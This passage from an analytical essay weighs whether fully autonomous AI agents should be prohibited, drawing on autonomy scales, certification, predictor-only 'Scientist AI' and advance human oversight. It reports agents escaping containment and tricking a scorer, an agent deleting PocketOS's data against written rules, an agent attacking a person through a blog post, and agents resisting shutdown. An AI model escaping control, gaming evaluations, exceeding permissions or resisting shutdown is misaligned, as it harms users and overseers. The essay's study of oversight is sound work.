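| Fully autonomous agent | The system | It writes and runs a new program to change the order records |

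Up to the fourth level, developers write every function in advance, even if they cannot predict the order in which the agent will use them. A shop that gives its multi-step agent no way to delete customer records can be fairly sure it won't delete any. At the top level, the agent can write the missing function itself.

In an earlier version of the scale, from Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), the developer still defines a fully autonomous agent's high-level functions, a detail the later paper leaves out. The earlier version is the better description for accountability, because a developer who decided an agent's broad purpose can be asked to defend that decision.

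### The part played by accountability

To find out how autonomy affects people, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They picked out 14 values from these sources, such as efficiency, privacy and safety, and considered how the benefits and risks for each value change from one level of autonomy to the next.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds that some risks, such as false statements, come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy. In other areas, autonomy can help or harm. An autonomous agent may save its user time, for example, but a long chain of errors takes longer to untangle. For privacy, safety and security, the paper finds that more autonomy only raises the risk. It concludes that, in general, the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise.

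"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues mainly from safety. It warns that actions that are harmless individually may combine to cause harm, and that an agent might design a process that gets around a safeguard. Below the highest level of autonomy, developers can block whole kinds of action, such as contact with outsiders. At the highest level, an agent that writes its own code could cause security breaches that its developers never foresaw.

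Accountability is not one of the 14 values, and the word appears only in a passage about autonomous weapons. If the developer of a fully autonomous agent promised to explain and pay for all the harm it did, nearly all of Mitchell and colleagues' objections would remain. Their paper therefore supports only the first premise of the argument from unanswered harm, that people control and foresee less of what a more autonomous agent does. Their discussion of trust is closer to the argument from abdicated judgement. They point out that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually right, which agrees with the experiments on automation bias.

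### Caution or prohibition?

The paper reports no accident rates or experiments, so its risk ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and some are hard to accept. An appendix states that a fully autonomous agent cannot verify or correct its fictional scenarios. But an agent that can run the code it writes can find mistakes it would otherwise miss, so this ability may reduce the risk of inaccuracy.

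Mitchell and colleagues also "find no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". Yet the same appendix lists benefits at the top level of autonomy, including complete automation of complex processes and possible environmental breakthroughs. These benefits may not outweigh the risks, but anyone arguing for prohibition has to consider them.

The proposal's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong reason to require a human decision before a nuclear launch. But those computers did not write their own code, and the danger came from what people might have done in response. The example supports human confirmation of catastrophic, irreversible actions at any level of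 the scale, but has little bearing on an agent that writes code for a low-stakes task, such as renaming photographs.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. OpenAI's test agents escaped from an environment meant to contain them, much as Mitchell and colleagues had feared. However, better monitoring might have stopped them, and a delay on one command would have saved PocketOS's data. These cases justify a prohibition where an escape could be catastrophic and nobody can show that containment works. For most other agents, they justify restrictions and monitoring.

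The paper's practical recommendations are also closer to caution. They are clear levels of autonomy, reliable ways to override an agent, and tests to verify that agents stay within their limits. In IST's interview *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, Mitchell said innovation was most needed in guardrails, security and privacy.

The analysis mostly compares agents with less autonomous agents, and seldom with the people who would otherwise do the work. Mitchell and colleagues mention that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent, but do not account for this in their conclusion about risk. Waymo's driverless cars would not be prohibited, since they do not write their own code, but their safety record suggests that ceding control to a machine can reduce total harm.

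### Whether writing code marks the right boundary

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their top level of autonomy with a program that creates code at a user's request and executes it. Agents such as Claude Code and Cursor now do this routinely. Taken literally, the example makes every coding agent fully autonomous, even one that writes ten lines to sort a spreadsheet and waits for permission to run them.

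The words "beyond predefined constraints" suggest a narrower class, which would exclude an agent confined to a closed environment. But OpenAI had confined its agents too, and they found a flaw and escaped. If the class depends on whether the constraints hold, a developer may not know that an agent belongs to it until the agent has escaped.

Neither reading covers dangerous agents that write no code. A refund agent could empty a shop's bank account using only the payment function its developer gave it. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did so only by publishing a blog post.

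Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) propose a different limit in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They distinguish systems that pursue set objectives, systems that also adapt to changes around them, and systems that develop their own objectives. They oppose only the third kind, and only when it lacks responsible human oversight. On this view, a coding agent that does what its user asked is permissible, however much code it writes.

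This is closer to what people fear, but objectives are harder to observe than code. It is debatable whether the OpenAI agents that tried to trick the scorer had developed a new objective or found a bad way to pursue the old one. Adewumi and colleagues also regard weapons that merely adapt to their surroundings as an existential threat if nobody oversees them responsibly. They seem to care more about the lack of oversight than about where the objectives come from.

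### Grading the user's role

The scale of Feng and colleagues, which treats autonomy as a design choice, depends on the user's role and not on the model's capability. At its highest level, the user can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot correct its work. The two scales can disagree sharply:

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
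| Coding agent that consults its user before every action | Fully autonomous, on the literal reading | Low autonomy |
| Refund agent with fixed functions that the shop can only watch or switch off | Multi-step agent | Highest level |
| Program that summarises complaints all day, unattended | Simple processor | Highest level, if the user can only watch or switch it off |

The user's role is usually more informative for accountability, because it shows who had a chance to intervene. But the last row shows that the role is a poor guide to danger, since a bad summary does less harm than a bad payment. Feng and colleagues treat the tools an agent can use separately, as its "agency". A regulator would need to know both the user's role and the agent's tools. At PocketOS, a password that gave broad access, left in an unrelated file, mattered more than the agent's level on either scale.

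Feng and colleagues think the highest level of autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, or where users would make the result worse because the information is too complex for them to follow. To keep other agents below that level, they propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it works at a certain level and no higher. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database would require a new certificate.

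This would help to hold developers to account, because a developer who removed an approval step without renewing the certificate would have broken a specific commitment. But users can approve actions without thinking even when the design requires their approval, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

### Machines that make moral decisions

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, make an allied argument about robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time. They reject the main reasons that researchers had given for building them:

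- Some researchers called such robots inevitable because machines already work where lives are at stake. But a machine can work there without making moral decisions. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, and the operator decides what to do.
- Others wanted moral robots to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that lawnmowers have guards over their blades, and that this makes them safe, not moral.
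- Others said that robots were becoming too complex to predict. The reply is to restrict where people use them. Nobody needs to worry about the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because it can do nothing else.
- Others expected robots to reason better than people. This assumes an agreed standard of moral truth, and people who stopped making moral decisions might lose the skill.

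Van Wynsberghe and Robbins complicate the case of the car that will not start until its driver passes a breath test. A woman has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She tries to escape in her car, but the lock stops it from starting. They use the example to show how hard it is to program the right response. It also counts against simple safety devices, since the lock could not take account of her situation. An emergency override would help her without requiring any moral reasoning by the car.

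Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and they put the burden of proof on those who want to build them. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' demand for a clear benefit, but not their prohibition, because van Wynsberghe and Robbins think autonomous robots can and should work in morally charged settings. Their advice to restrict the setting is also harder to follow for an agent with a browser, an email account and a bank card than for a program that plays Go.

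### Systems that predict but do not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that people could lose control of AI agents altogether, which might lead to human extinction. They argue that nobody yet knows how to give an agent goals that reliably exclude harmful behaviour. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so even an agent with a harmless task might resist being switched off. They call for precaution because the harm could be extreme and its probability is unknown. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio connects that year's incidents with the same problem of AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

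"Scientist AI" is a proposed alternative to autonomous agents that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. Scientists could use it in research, and developers could use it to check agents' proposed actions.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software update. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the surrounding system compares them with safety limits before allowing the update. If the limit on the probability of a serious failure were 1% and the estimate were 3%, the system would not allow the update. Somebody has to choose that limit, and others can ask that person to justify it.

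A limit on each action is not enough for an agent that takes many actions. If every permitted action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm over 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The limit would therefore have to cover the whole task.

Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn their predictor into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding the results back to it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that such a system can predict agents without being an agent itself, but accepts that people could use it in an agentic system. People can also abdicate their judgement to a predictor that never acts, as Friedman and Kahn's imaginary hospital illustrates.

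### Lost benefits and competition

One objection to all these proposals is that people would lose useful help, because many tasks are worth handing to an agent only if nobody has to approve each step. Programmers would lose tools they use daily if the prohibition covered every agent that writes and runs code. The loss would be much smaller if it covered only agents that nobody can restrain, because few customers want one.

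Even under this reply, agents need limits. The benefit comes from skipping approvals, which doesn't require giving an agent access to everything. Pattie Maes's Kasbah agents, for example, worked unattended within their sellers' price limits. The person who saves time may also not be the one who bears the risk, as PocketOS's customers discovered.

Competition is a more serious problem for any developer who wants to hold back alone. Suppose two companies would both prefer a world without fully autonomous agents, but each expects to lose its customers if only the other sells such agents. Both will then sell them. Bengio and colleagues describe these pressures between companies and countries, and conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope that safer systems with many of the same benefits would make agreement easier.

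Even if the argument from competition is right, everyone might be better off if all developers held back. The argument therefore supports a common rule, but gives no reason to favour the agents themselves. It also does not excuse a company that releases a dangerous agent, because Thompson's answer to officials who say someone else would have done the same applies to companies too.

### Directing an agent in advance

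Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, deny that people must either approve an agent's steps or leave it without direction. They imagine the head of a research group who uses an agent to handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so checking each one would defeat the purpose. Instead, she writes what they call a "normative agenda" before it starts. Hers might contain:

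- **Purposes:** answer routine messages and arrange meetings.
- **Boundaries:** never send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations:** students depend on her for supervision, and colleagues expect confidentiality.
- **Triggers for handing back control:** ask her when a request is unusual or the stakes are high.

Afterwards she reads the records and revises the agenda. She might find that the agent had a good reason for every meeting it declined, but that most of the people it turned away were students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She could have approved each refusal separately without noticing the pattern. In this respect, directing the agent in advance and then reviewing its decisions properly can protect her judgement better than approving each one as it comes up.

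The arrangement also settles who must answer for harm. Under Kiener's idea of strict answerability, the person who wrote the agent's agenda owes an explanation for harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. If the agenda was sound but the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer too. An agent can then be autonomous in the engineer's sense and still act under human direction, which removes much of the reason for the accountability objection.

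Baum and colleagues concede that the agenda must actually govern what the agent does, and that its owner must be able to inspect and correct the results. They cite the experiments in *Agents of Chaos* as sobering evidence about present systems, and argue that people should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet these conditions. For those agents, their practical conclusion is nearly the same as that of Mitchell and colleagues, though they do not call for a permanent ban.

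They also warn that agendas and review records can create an illusion of control. PocketOS had written safety rules, but its agent broke them. In Yan's experiment, most people who set permissions beforehand only put off the decision. Writing a good agenda takes the time and thought that many people hope to save by delegating.

The account of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues leave for later work cases in which agents negotiate with one another, several people share oversight, or an institution is in charge instead of a person. Strictly, the account excludes even the refund shop, unless the shop names one employee to write the agenda and answer for it.
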